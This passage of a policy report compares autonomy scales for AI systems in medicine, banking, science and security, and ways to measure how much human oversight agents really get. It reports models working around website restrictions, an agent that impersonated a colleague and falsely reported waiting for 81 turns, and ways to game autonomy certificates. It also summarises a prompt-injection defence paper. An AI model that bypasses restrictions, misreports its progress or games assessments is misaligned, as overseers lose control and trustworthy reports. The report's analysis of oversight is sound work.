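People from several of these groups helped write the scale. Frank, a former chief medical officer of the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, co-chaired the AMA working group that drafted Appendix S. He also co-chairs the committee that proposed the 2026 revision and sits on the panel that accepted it. His co-authors on the 2022 article, which draws on their experience of developing the scale, include people from Digital Diagnostics, the equipment maker Philips and the insurer CVS/Aetna.

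The working group considered Digital Diagnostics' autonomous eye test while it was writing the definitions, and the code for that test became the scale's standard example of the autonomous class. The company had a direct interest in payment, and it publicly thanked CMS for the first national rate (Digital Diagnostics, 2021). This does not prove that the company bent the definition. The group could hardly have defined autonomous software sensibly without looking at an existing autonomous product, and the company's staff knew that product best.

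The 2026 revision doesn't clearly favour physicians either. It no longer always requires them to interpret and report in the augmentative class, but it guarantees them a role where software reports only a likelihood. The new duty to review Level III systems may also give them another service to bill for. In the augmentative class, they may lose less than it seems, because the revised text says that existing codes, such as those for an office visit, typically cover the physician's work on an augmentative result. A physician could then be paid for the visit while the new code pays for the software.

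### The challenge to the AMA's control

Critics in Congress have mostly attacked the AMA's ownership of the codes. Cassidy (2025), the Republican senator who chairs the Senate health committee, accused the AMA in a letter of abusing a "government-backed monopoly" to charge excessive fees. He noted that it took in $513.2 million in 2024, including $281.4 million from books and digital content, and that only about 26% of American physicians are members. His criticism went beyond billing to the AMA's positions on diversity programmes and gender-affirming care.

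The House Oversight Committee (2026) raised a different concern in a letter to CMS, arguing that the set had grown to more than 7,800 codes through a process "largely driven by external stakeholders". Then in July 2026 CMS asked for comments on alternatives to CPT, citing long-standing concern about relying on "a private organization with such an obvious conflict of interest", as Fierce Healthcare reported. That remark was about the AMA committee that recommends how much services are worth, which is separate from the panel that words the codes.

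Cassidy's letter does not mention AI, and the case against the AMA's fees doesn't show that Appendix S is biased. The AMA told Cassidy that it charges $18.50 per user a year, or $0.24 per member for health plans. These fees don't depend on how the panel classifies a product, so the AMA has no direct reason to prefer one class. It does have an indirect interest, because it wants to protect its members' income and keep a code set that insurers can't do without.

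In its defence, the AMA says other national medical specialty organisations appoint more than half of the panel's 21 members, insurers' representatives hold several seats, and government bodies have non-voting liaisons. It describes the review of Appendix S as open and transparent, with contributions from dozens of stakeholders over several months. The contributors it names are industry, insurers, medical societies and officials from CMS and the FDA, but no patient groups.

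The claim of consultation has some independent support. The consultant Bruce Quinn's blog, Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), described "vigorous" debate at two panel meetings before the vote and told readers how to see the draft and comment. Quinn mainly worried that the panel would apply rules designed for fields such as radiology to genetic testing, where complex software is routine and physician work is not the main input. A scale that grades software by what it leaves for the physician is a poor fit for such testing.

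However, the process was less open than a public consultation. Anyone commenting in writing had to register as an interested party, disclose their interests and sign a confidentiality agreement. The panel's published decision on Appendix S is a single sentence saying that it had clarified the three definitions. Outsiders can compare the old and new texts, but they can't see who asked for "likelihood of" to move to the assistive class, or why the panel agreed.

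## Finance and other professional work: levels tied to stated limits

Banks have no equivalent of the driving levels or the AMA's Appendix S for describing their AI agents. US banking regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make a detailed proposal to fill this gap. They tie each agent's level of autonomy to a written statement of the agent's limits and grade the evidence for that statement separately.

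The proposal is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026. One of its six authors, Mike Hsu, now at Cambridge Judge Business School, used to run the agency that supervises national banks in the United States. Hsu, Medha Bankhwal and Bennett Hillenbrand belong to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs benchmarks for AI, and Bankhwal is also at Mezuro. Of the other three authors, one works at the software company Zendesk, one at the Wharton business school, and one at both the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute.

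### Five tiers and who takes over

The draft has five tiers of autonomy, adapted mainly from driving and aviation. Each tier is defined by what the agent does and who provides the fallback.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Only reads or suggests | Nobody; a person is already doing the job | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
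| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | The person, at any time | Drafts an email that a manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every important action | The person, at any time | Checks a loan applicant's credit and income and fills in the application, pausing before each change to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Does the whole task, asking for help when it is uncertain or a stated trigger occurs | The person, once the agent asks | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and passes on the difficult ones |
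| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval; software blocks everything else | The system, by going into a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

T3 and T4 differ in the same way as Levels 3 and 4 of the driving scale. No tier corresponds to driving's Level 5, because every tier assumes the agent has limits. If nobody has specified an agent's limits or fallback, the agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The bank then has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

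Hsu and colleagues also assign tiers by how an agent is set up and used, whereas the driving scale assigns levels by what the designer intended. A bank may design its loan agent for T2, with a clerk approving each step, but if the clerk approves everything without looking, the agent counts as T3. A software seller can't determine the tier either, because it depends on the bank's setup and use of the product.

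A higher tier is not necessarily riskier. A T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that hands problems to a person who has stopped paying attention.

### Why a tier is not yet a claim

An agent that reads market news all night and one that sends payments all night could both be at T4. To tell them apart, the draft pairs the tier with the agent's operating domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

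The operating domain covers the kind of work, the data, the customers, the country and the consequences of a mistake. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance, from handling complaints to rebalancing investments, and expect the list to grow. They sort actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard the actions are to undo. Reading is A1, drafting something for a person is A3, contacting a customer is A7 and moving money is A9. The last class, A12, is creating other agents or giving them access. Based on actions alone, they consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for someone to approve with one click.

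The draft lists 55 controls, including approval steps, limited login permissions, spending caps and a tested off switch. The bank and its regulators choose among them, but the bank must record which controls it has and how it knows that they work.

Together, these parts make up the scope of a claim:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment, meaning one agent as a particular bank has set it up. T is its tier, O its operating domain, A⁺ the classes of action it may take, A⁻ the classes it may not take, and C its controls. With this notation, the bank claims that the agent works reliably at this tier and in this domain, taking the permitted actions and not the prohibited ones, with these controls switched on.

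The full document, called an Agent Reliability Profile, adds four more parts:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with the source of each piece. F is the set of "floors", conditions the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. V is how long the claim lasts and what would end it. I identifies the agent, the issuer and the method, and includes the signatures.

A product needs a separate profile at each bank that uses it. A test copy that can only read data also needs a different profile from a live copy that can change data, even if the software is identical.

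### A trade-surveillance agent

Banks monitor trades for signs of insider dealing and market manipulation. In the draft's one-line example of a T3 agent, software closes low-scoring alerts and records its reasons. It escalates any alert that has an unknown pattern or involves a restricted security, such as shares in a company about which the bank holds confidential information.

The draft works out full claims for two other agents, one that writes code and one that reviews alerts about possible money laundering. A claim for the surveillance agent could follow the same pattern. The details here are invented, apart from the tier and the rules for closing alerts and passing them on:

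- **Tier:** T3. The agent handles each alert from start to finish and calls an analyst if it finds an unknown pattern or a restricted security.
- **Operating domain:** Alerts about share trades by the bank's London desk.
- **Permitted actions:** Read and analyse trading records, write case notes, send alerts to an analyst, and close alerts that score below 20 out of 100.
- **Prohibited actions:** Contact traders or clients, block trades, move money, report anyone to a regulator, change permissions or create other agents.
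- **Controls:** The agent can't alter trading records. The case system refuses to let it close an alert that scores 20 or more, and sends every restricted security to an analyst. The bank logs each action and rechecks a sample of closed alerts.

Hsu and colleagues want every part of a claim to be falsifiable, so that someone could make an observation that proves it wrong.

| Part | An observation that would falsify it |
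|---|---|
| Tier | The agent closes an alert with an unknown pattern without asking, or it asks and the analyst takes over too late |
| Operating domain | The agent processes an alert about a bond trade instead of stopping |
| Actions | The agent's login would let it email a trader, even though it has never done so |
| Controls | The bank's policy requires the rule for restricted securities, but the rule is off in the live system |

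An examiner can check the actions and many of the controls from permissions and settings, before anything goes wrong. The tier is harder to check, because at T3 it also depends on how quickly and well the analyst responds.

The example also shows a weakness in the action classes. Closing a case is in class A6 whether the alert is a false alarm or the only sign of insider dealing, so permission for A6 would cover both, and the score limit has to separate them. The draft's coding example handles a similar problem by permitting only "selected" actions within a class, and most real claims will probably need to do the same. Otherwise, two banks could list the same classes for agents with very different powers.

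The floors catch failures that an average would hide. For the anti-money-laundering agent, they include never attempting to contact a customer and never inventing facts in a case report. If the surveillance agent had the same floors, it could assess 99% of alerts correctly and still fail for trying once to email a client.

### Three grades of evidence and a benchmark

A bank could write down all of these limits without checking any of them. The draft therefore grades the evidence behind a profile:

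| Grade | What happens | Who vouches for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Asserted | The bank compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests | The bank |
| Level 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | The bank |
| Level 3, Verified | An independent assessor runs the tests in the bank's environment | The assessor |

If the bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's login allows changes, even a Level 1 profile must include that conflict. At Level 2, the bank tests what the agent can actually do.

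The tier, domain, actions and controls can each have a different grade, and the lowest one becomes the headline:

headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose the bank has itself tested the surveillance agent's tier (2) but only asserted its operating domain (1), and an outside assessor has verified the agent's actions and controls (3 each). The headline is Level 1, the lowest of the four grades, rather than the average of 2.25, which avoids the problem with averages in telecom scores. The profile still shows all four grades, so the bank gets credit for the outside checks.

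The lowest grade, Level 1, is hard to reconcile with the rule about tiers, however. An agent reaches T2 only if people's approvals are real, and checking that requires records of what those people did. But a bank can issue a Level 1 profile from documents and settings alone, so a T2 label at Level 1 may mean only that the bank has told its staff to approve each step.

A benchmark result would be reported separately from the grade. An independent assessor would run each agent in a shared artificial environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. Banks could then compare their agents, which they can't do with the three grades because each bank tests in its own environment. A good result wouldn't raise the grade, because it adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in the bank's live systems. The benchmark doesn't exist yet, and Hsu and colleagues expect it to be the most expensive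 part of the scheme.

They treat tests of products in a similar way. MLCommons (2025) had already proposed an Agentic Product Maturity Ladder. A product moves up the ladder by meeting a series of reliability requirements for a specific task, such as staying within set boundaries. A bank can cite such a result in a profile but can't substitute it for the profile, because the bank may have given the product powers that the test did not cover.

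### When a claim expires

In both of the draft's worked examples, the claim lasts one month, or until a material change if that comes sooner. Changes that would normally void a profile include:

- using the agent for a new kind of work
- permitting actions with more serious consequences
- removing an important control
- giving the agent new access
- changing how it delegates work to other agents
- changing the model or surrounding software in a way that could alter its behaviour

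The draft describes a bank agent that sorts out problem payments. When the seller releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. This is sensible because the earlier tests covered different software, but it could be a lot of work. Sellers update models often, and an outside assessor's report that stays valid for only a month may be worth buying only for the riskiest agents. The draft gives no cost estimates, but it includes a plan to measure the effort of producing Level 1 profiles and to go no further if they prove too expensive or don't help anyone make decisions.

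The number of agents makes this harder. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform, stating the highest tier and the widest set of actions that any agent on it can have. The agents' own profiles can then rely on the platform's profile. If even one agent exceeds these limits, the platform's claim is false and every profile that relies on it is void. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates the risk.

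### What the draft leaves open

A profile covers only whether the agent works reliably within its limits, not whether it is fair, complies with consumer law, makes decisions that people can explain, or has adequate cybersecurity. A loan agent could have a Level 3 profile and still treat some groups of applicants unfairly.

Nobody has yet shown that two people using the scheme would describe the same agent in the same way, and Hsu and colleagues make this the first thing to test. Later researchers could not reproduce the classifications in the nuclear simulator study discussed earlier, which is a reason for caution. Hsu and colleagues also concede in the draft that agents can change between tests, that test environments are simpler than real ones, and that banks with old computer systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach.

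Banks and sellers both have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The draft's main defence is to treat a claim without evidence as unprofiled, so a bank can't gain by leaving out evidence. This is better than accepting a firm's word, but someone has to insist on the rule, and the draft does not settle who would qualify as an independent assessor.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a non-profit sponsor reduces commercial conflicts of interest. This is only partly reassuring, because the firms that build and use the agents still have a voice in how others will describe those agents. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body that monitors the financial system, puts the consortium's members and partners at more than 125 organisations, many of them leading technology companies. The consortium's finance working group includes several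 banks.

The scheme also has a competitor, TrustX for Finance, which the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched in June with a working group led by banks. TrustX sorts AI systems by autonomy, authority, reach and persistence. If banks split between the two vocabularies, supervisors will still have trouble comparing agents, which is the problem the MLCommons draft was meant to solve.

### Scientific research

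Scientists have been more willing to build the limits into the levels themselves. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes six levels for systems that do research:

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs calculations or searches on request | Everything else |
| 1 | Does one defined task, such as analysing data | Set the task and interpret the result |
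| 2 | Combines several tasks and may propose experiments | Run the research and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, then learns from the results | Set the question, the possible experiments and the operating limits |
| 4 | Also forms its own smaller questions and hypotheses | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review |
| 5 | Finds important problems and invents new concepts and methods | Need not take part in the discovery |

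King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability, risk and the importance of the results. A Level 3 system could make a major discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work. The MLCommons draft makes a similar separation, but King has no equivalent of its expiry dates or grades of evidence.

Evidence for autonomy levels is a problem in this field too. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) marks the systems whose level rests only on their authors' claims. It also rates each system at the highest level it has reached, which can make a system look more autonomous than it is in most of its work.

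King argues that the field should use a single autonomy framework, but it already has several. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) offers a scale for large national facilities that many research teams share. The paper cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, as a demonstration of Level 5 because its experiments run without human supervision. King describes A-Lab as a self-driving laboratory, a kind of system that works within a defined experimental domain, which fits King's Level 3. The same laboratory can therefore be two levels higher on one scale than on another published the same year.

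*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, which presents the scale for shared facilities, also rejects Level 5. It calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk because a failed experiment at such a facility can be very costly and users' experiments vary widely. It aims for Levels 3 and 4. A laboratory that owns its equipment and does one kind of chemistry might reasonably choose a different target.

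Nine developers of an AI model concluded that a level for each task was more informative than one for the whole workflow. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), they rated how autonomously AI agents had worked on 11 kinds of task. Running experiments and deploying the model reached Level 4 out of 5, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms reached only Level 2. The developers were rating their own project, so the exact levels are weak evidence, but the gap between routine work and design is plausible.

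### Security teams

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix sets a separate level for each kind of action within a job. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the matrix has a row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse, and it separates five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting.

It also has five levels of autonomy, numbered from 0:

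- **0, Manual:** A person does all the work.
- **1, Advisory:** The AI recommends an action, and a person carries it out.
- **2, Supervised:** The AI acts once a person approves.
- **3, Conditional:** The AI acts within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- **4, Independent:** The AI acts alone, and a person checks afterwards.

A company can sometimes justify giving an AI agent more autonomy by changing the action it takes, even if the AI itself hasn't improved. Suppose an agent removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. It might read the mailboxes at Level 4 but delete messages only at Level 2, because a wrong deletion could permanently destroy a genuine email. If the agent moves suspicious messages into quarantine instead, an administrator can restore any genuine ones, and the company can let the agent handle routine removals alone.

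The permission has an expiry date, as in the MLCommons draft, and a new model or version is a reason to review it early. The company also writes down what would make it reduce the agent's autonomy, such as two wrongly removed messages in a quarter.

For an agent with mixed duties, the matrix is easier to read than a profile. The MLCommons draft gives the whole deployment one tier, so a bank that wants an agent to close alerts on its own but ask before sending an email has to specify that difference in the controls. But the matrix mainly records a company's own decisions. It doesn't grade evidence, so a customer or regulator can't tell from it whether anyone outside the company has checked those decisions.

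### What "Level 3" means

Level 3 means very different things across the scales in this report. *Position: Intelligent Science Laboratory Requires the Integration of Cognitive and Embodied AI* (2025) has only four levels, so its Level 3 is the most autonomous laboratory it describes.

| Field | What Level 3 means | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The car drives under defined conditions; a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction | 5 |
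| AI agents in general (Feng) | The agent leads the work and consults the user | 5 |
| Telecom networks | Software carries out the work but shares analysis and decisions with people | 5 |
| Medicine | Software starts treatment; a physician oversees the results | III |
| Finance, autonomy tier | The agent does the whole task and asks for help when necessary | T4 |
| Finance, grade of evidence | An independent assessor has tested the claim | 3 |
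| Scientific research (King) | The system runs experiments on a question that people have set | 5 |
| Intelligent laboratories | The laboratory makes discoveries from start to finish and keeps improving itself | 3 |
| Security | The AI acts within limits; a person handles exceptions | 4 |

The level number alone doesn't show what a person has to do, or when. A hospital that staffed its Level III insulin software like a Level 3 car might pay someone to wait for a request to take over but have nobody checking whether the doses were working.

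Converting the levels to a common scale would not help, because the steps measure different things. Level III is the top level in medicine, but that does not make the insulin software as autonomous as a car that can drive anywhere. The conversion would also leave out the operating domain, so a system that handles one narrow task could appear equal to one that runs a whole research programme.

Finance has the same problem within a single document, which numbers both the levels of autonomy and the grades of evidence. A seller could truthfully advertise "Level 3" for a T1 agent that only drafts emails, as long as an independent assessor had verified its profile. A T3 agent that closes alerts on its own might have only a Level 1 profile, which requires no tests. Using letters for the grades of evidence would remove that confusion.

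## Measuring the level at which a system really works

If a clerk must approve every payment in an invoice system but does so without looking, the system is more autonomous in practice than its stated level. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the real level, but each captures only part of it.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the code | The approval steps and limits that developers built in | How the system behaves and how people respond to it |
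| Assisted evaluation | The least help with which the system passes a test | How much freedom the system has at work |
| Counting interventions | How often the system needs a person's consent | Whether that person thought about the answer |
| Logs of real use | What users approve, interrupt and leave alone | Why they did so, and often whether the work was right |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers catch mistakes | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |

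### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated ten applications that used AutoGen, free software for building AI agents that can work in teams. Three researchers read each application's source code, without running it, and scored the application as low, middle or high on five attributes. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

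| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet access, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the computer it runs on | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | The agents interact in a fixed order | The agents interact with no set end | 3 | 0.67 |
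| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was fairly good, at 0.64, but the raters agreed least about actions, which probably matter most to the risk. Developers can add their own tools to AutoGen or combine it with other software, so the code of one framework may not show everything an agent can do.

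Human involvement looks easier to check because AutoGen has a setting for it, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", but even "always" can be misleading. An agent on that setting asks for input after every step, but if the developer has given it an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay if nobody responds, as at step 6 of the 1978 list.

Teams of agents are even harder to rate. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent consults a person while the others work without one. The raters gave Dream Team the highest autonomy level for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because the person is only a fallback in Dream Team but the main source of input in GraphRAG. Still, a method that rates such similar designs at opposite ends of the scale needs more detailed rules. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying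 several searches is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suggest that it depends on what the person is approving.

Code inspection requires few resources, and an assessor can do it before anyone uses the product if the seller provides the code. It is better at ruling out low autonomy than at confirming it. If the code has no approval step, nobody approves actions within the system, but finding such a step doesn't tell an assessor what happens when the agent reaches it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, so a declared level may not be enforced.

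### Adding help until the system succeeds

Feng and colleagues object that code inspection can't capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which an agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks with a user standing by. The assessor chooses a pass mark, T, and then proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent works alone. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts approving or rejecting its proposals, as at Level 4.
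3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and feedback, as at Level 3.
4. The user becomes more and more involved until the agent reaches T.
5. The assessor reads the user's record of the help given and assigns the matching level.

An agent at Level 1 would need all five rounds, so the assessor can save time by starting at the level that seems most likely. The user can also be another AI. Feng and colleagues sketch the procedure and report no results from it.

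The measured level of autonomy can depend on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 72% of its tasks alone, 84% with approvals, 93% with advice and 97% when the user shares the work.

| Pass mark | Level assigned |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 95% | 2 |

The agent is the same in every row. An assessor could also raise its level by choosing easier tasks.

A deeper problem with the test, mentioned earlier, is that the least help an agent needs depends partly on its capability, whereas its developers choose how autonomous it is. They could require an excellent invoice agent to stop before every payment and let a poor one pay without asking.

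If the assessor switches off the excellent agent's approval step for the first round, the agent passes without help and is rated Level 5, even though at work it can't send any money without a clerk's approval. The assessor can easily avoid this by leaving the approval step on. The agent then gets stuck in the first round, passes in the second and is rated Level 4, as its developers intended.

The poor agent fails when it works alone, and may need so much help during the test that it is placed at Level 2 or even Level 1. A buyer who saw that low level would assume that people closely supervise the agent at work, when in fact it makes many mistakes and nobody helps or supervises it.

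The test is more useful if its result is kept separate from the agent's level. The test estimates how much help the agent needs, while the code and logs show how much it gets. If an agent needs a collaborator to do acceptable work but has only an approver, its owner should add supervision or give it an easier job.

Feng and colleagues also suggest using the test for "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the outside body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. A developer who wanted a low certificate could exploit the minimum-help rule by making the agent ask for help it didn't need, then removing the requests after the test.

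### Benchmark scores and real work

The usefulness of an assisted evaluation also depends on how closely its tasks resemble the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, therefore built a test from its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds the models to the same standards as its human staff.

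Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index that combines results from many benchmarks. The index scores for the October models come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) tested their successors in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

| Models | Index | Average on hand-graded work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 and 164 | 65% each |
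| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied | 65% and 82% |

Two models with similar index scores can therefore score the same on real work or 17 points apart. None of the six models in the November test met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The tasks all come from one organisation, so the gap might be smaller or larger elsewhere. But 17 points is large enough that a company shouldn't assume that two models with similar index scores need the same supervision.

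The hand-graded score is better evidence about whether it is wise to let a model work alone, though neither number is a level of autonomy.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to be cautious about using an AI as the standby user in an assisted evaluation, especially if the same model runs the agent.

### Counting interventions

A simpler approach is to count how often a system has to ask a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures for this. The paper deals with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an AI agent in an email or web page. Its defence tracks which data is untrustworthy and asks for approval only if an action might break a security rule.

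The first measure is the human-intervention load, the total number of interventions in the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the task completion rate at *k*, written TCR@k, the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions in each. If *vᵢ* is the number of interventions in task *i*, and *n* is the number of tasks:

load = sum of *vᵢ* over the completed tasks

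TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with *vᵢ* ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*

Suppose an agent handles these ten invented invoices:

| Invoice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Completed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The load is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 9. The completion rate depends on how many interventions the company will accept for each invoice:

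| Most interventions allowed (*k*) | Invoices completed | TCR@k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% |
| 4 or more | 8 | 80% |

If the agent completes 80% of invoices but only 30% on its own, a seller could truthfully quote the first figure and a critic the second. Kolluri and colleagues say that earlier tests of security software mixed these two kinds of measure. Researchers gave the protected agents no human help, but compared them with unprotected agents under a measure that in effect allowed unlimited help. This made the protection's drawbacks look larger than they were. When Kolluri and colleagues counted human interventions, they found that even a basic form of their defence reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

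The load excludes the two failed invoices, which account for 9 of the 18 interventions. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a real user would notice the lack of progress, refuse some requests and stop the agent. Excluding the failed invoices makes sense for comparing security software, but a manager planning staff hours needs to count those nine interventions too, because a clerk has to deal with them.

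Leaving out failures also means that a worse agent can have a better load. If the agent could no longer complete invoice 8, its load would fall from 9 to 5. Anyone who publishes the load should therefore publish the completion rate with it.

Interventions also differ in how many actions they cover. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' examples, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which would normally need approval. If the user instead approves the email as a trustworthy source, the agent carries out all ten, and the number of interventions falls from ten to one. Whether the user has lost any control depends on how carefully they read the list. The measures can't detect this, because they assume that a person grants every request on a completed task.

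A low count also doesn't mean that the work is sound, because an agent may not notice that it needs help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

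Wang and colleagues describe another run, in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who counted only requests for approval would have seen nothing wrong.

### Logs of real use

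Tests use tasks that an assessor has chosen, while logs record what people do with a product in their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API data they could see only individual actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and they sampled nearly a million of these.

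Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. The researchers compared people with different amounts of experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve every step, but instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt.

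However, the logs don't show how closely people followed the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. The researchers classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, the most common reason, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

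The rise in auto-approval may also have other explanations. Some users may not have known about the setting at first. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better model capability was not the only cause. But duration is a weak measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

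Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Here the success rate gives some evidence about the quality of the work as interventions fell, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise least closely the work that is hardest to check. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may also review the results later, and Anthropic can't see those reviews.

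Other oversight happens before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that software developers begin supervising their coding agents while setting them up and planning the work. A developer who limits an agent to one folder may have good reason to approve fewer of its actions individually, but would look careless if judged only by a log of approvals.

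The study's source is also a reason for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers can use its agents with less effort. It concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may well be right, but Anthropic chose the measures and its own model classified the data. Outsiders can't check the conversations, and for privacy reasons even Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect them by hand. Anthropic discloses most of these limits, and no outsider could have done the study without its data. An independent assessor with access to the same logs would mainly want to add a count of the mistakes that users let through.

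### How approval becomes a formality

Checking takes effort every time but helps only when something is wrong. If an invoice system is nearly always right, a clerk who approves every invoice without reading it will almost always make the same decision as a clerk who reads each one carefully, and will finish sooner.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without careful checking. The users mentioned time pressure, low stakes and a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose not to check carefully, while others realised only afterwards that they hadn't, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. One user pointed out that even a long exchange can be mindless if the user's replies are mostly "yes", "no" or "this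 did not work, fix this".

In the MLCommons draft for banks, a claim about an agent's tier fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. But someone has to decide which patterns in the logs count as reflexive, and most of these patterns can also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Suggests a formality | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | The clerk approves in 3 seconds what takes 30 seconds to read | The clerk had already checked the invoice elsewhere |
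| Edits | Nobody ever changes a draft | The drafts are good |
| Rejections | Nobody ever says no | The system rarely makes mistakes |
| Planted errors | Reviewers approve invoices that the company knows to be wrong | The planted errors are harder to spot than real ones |

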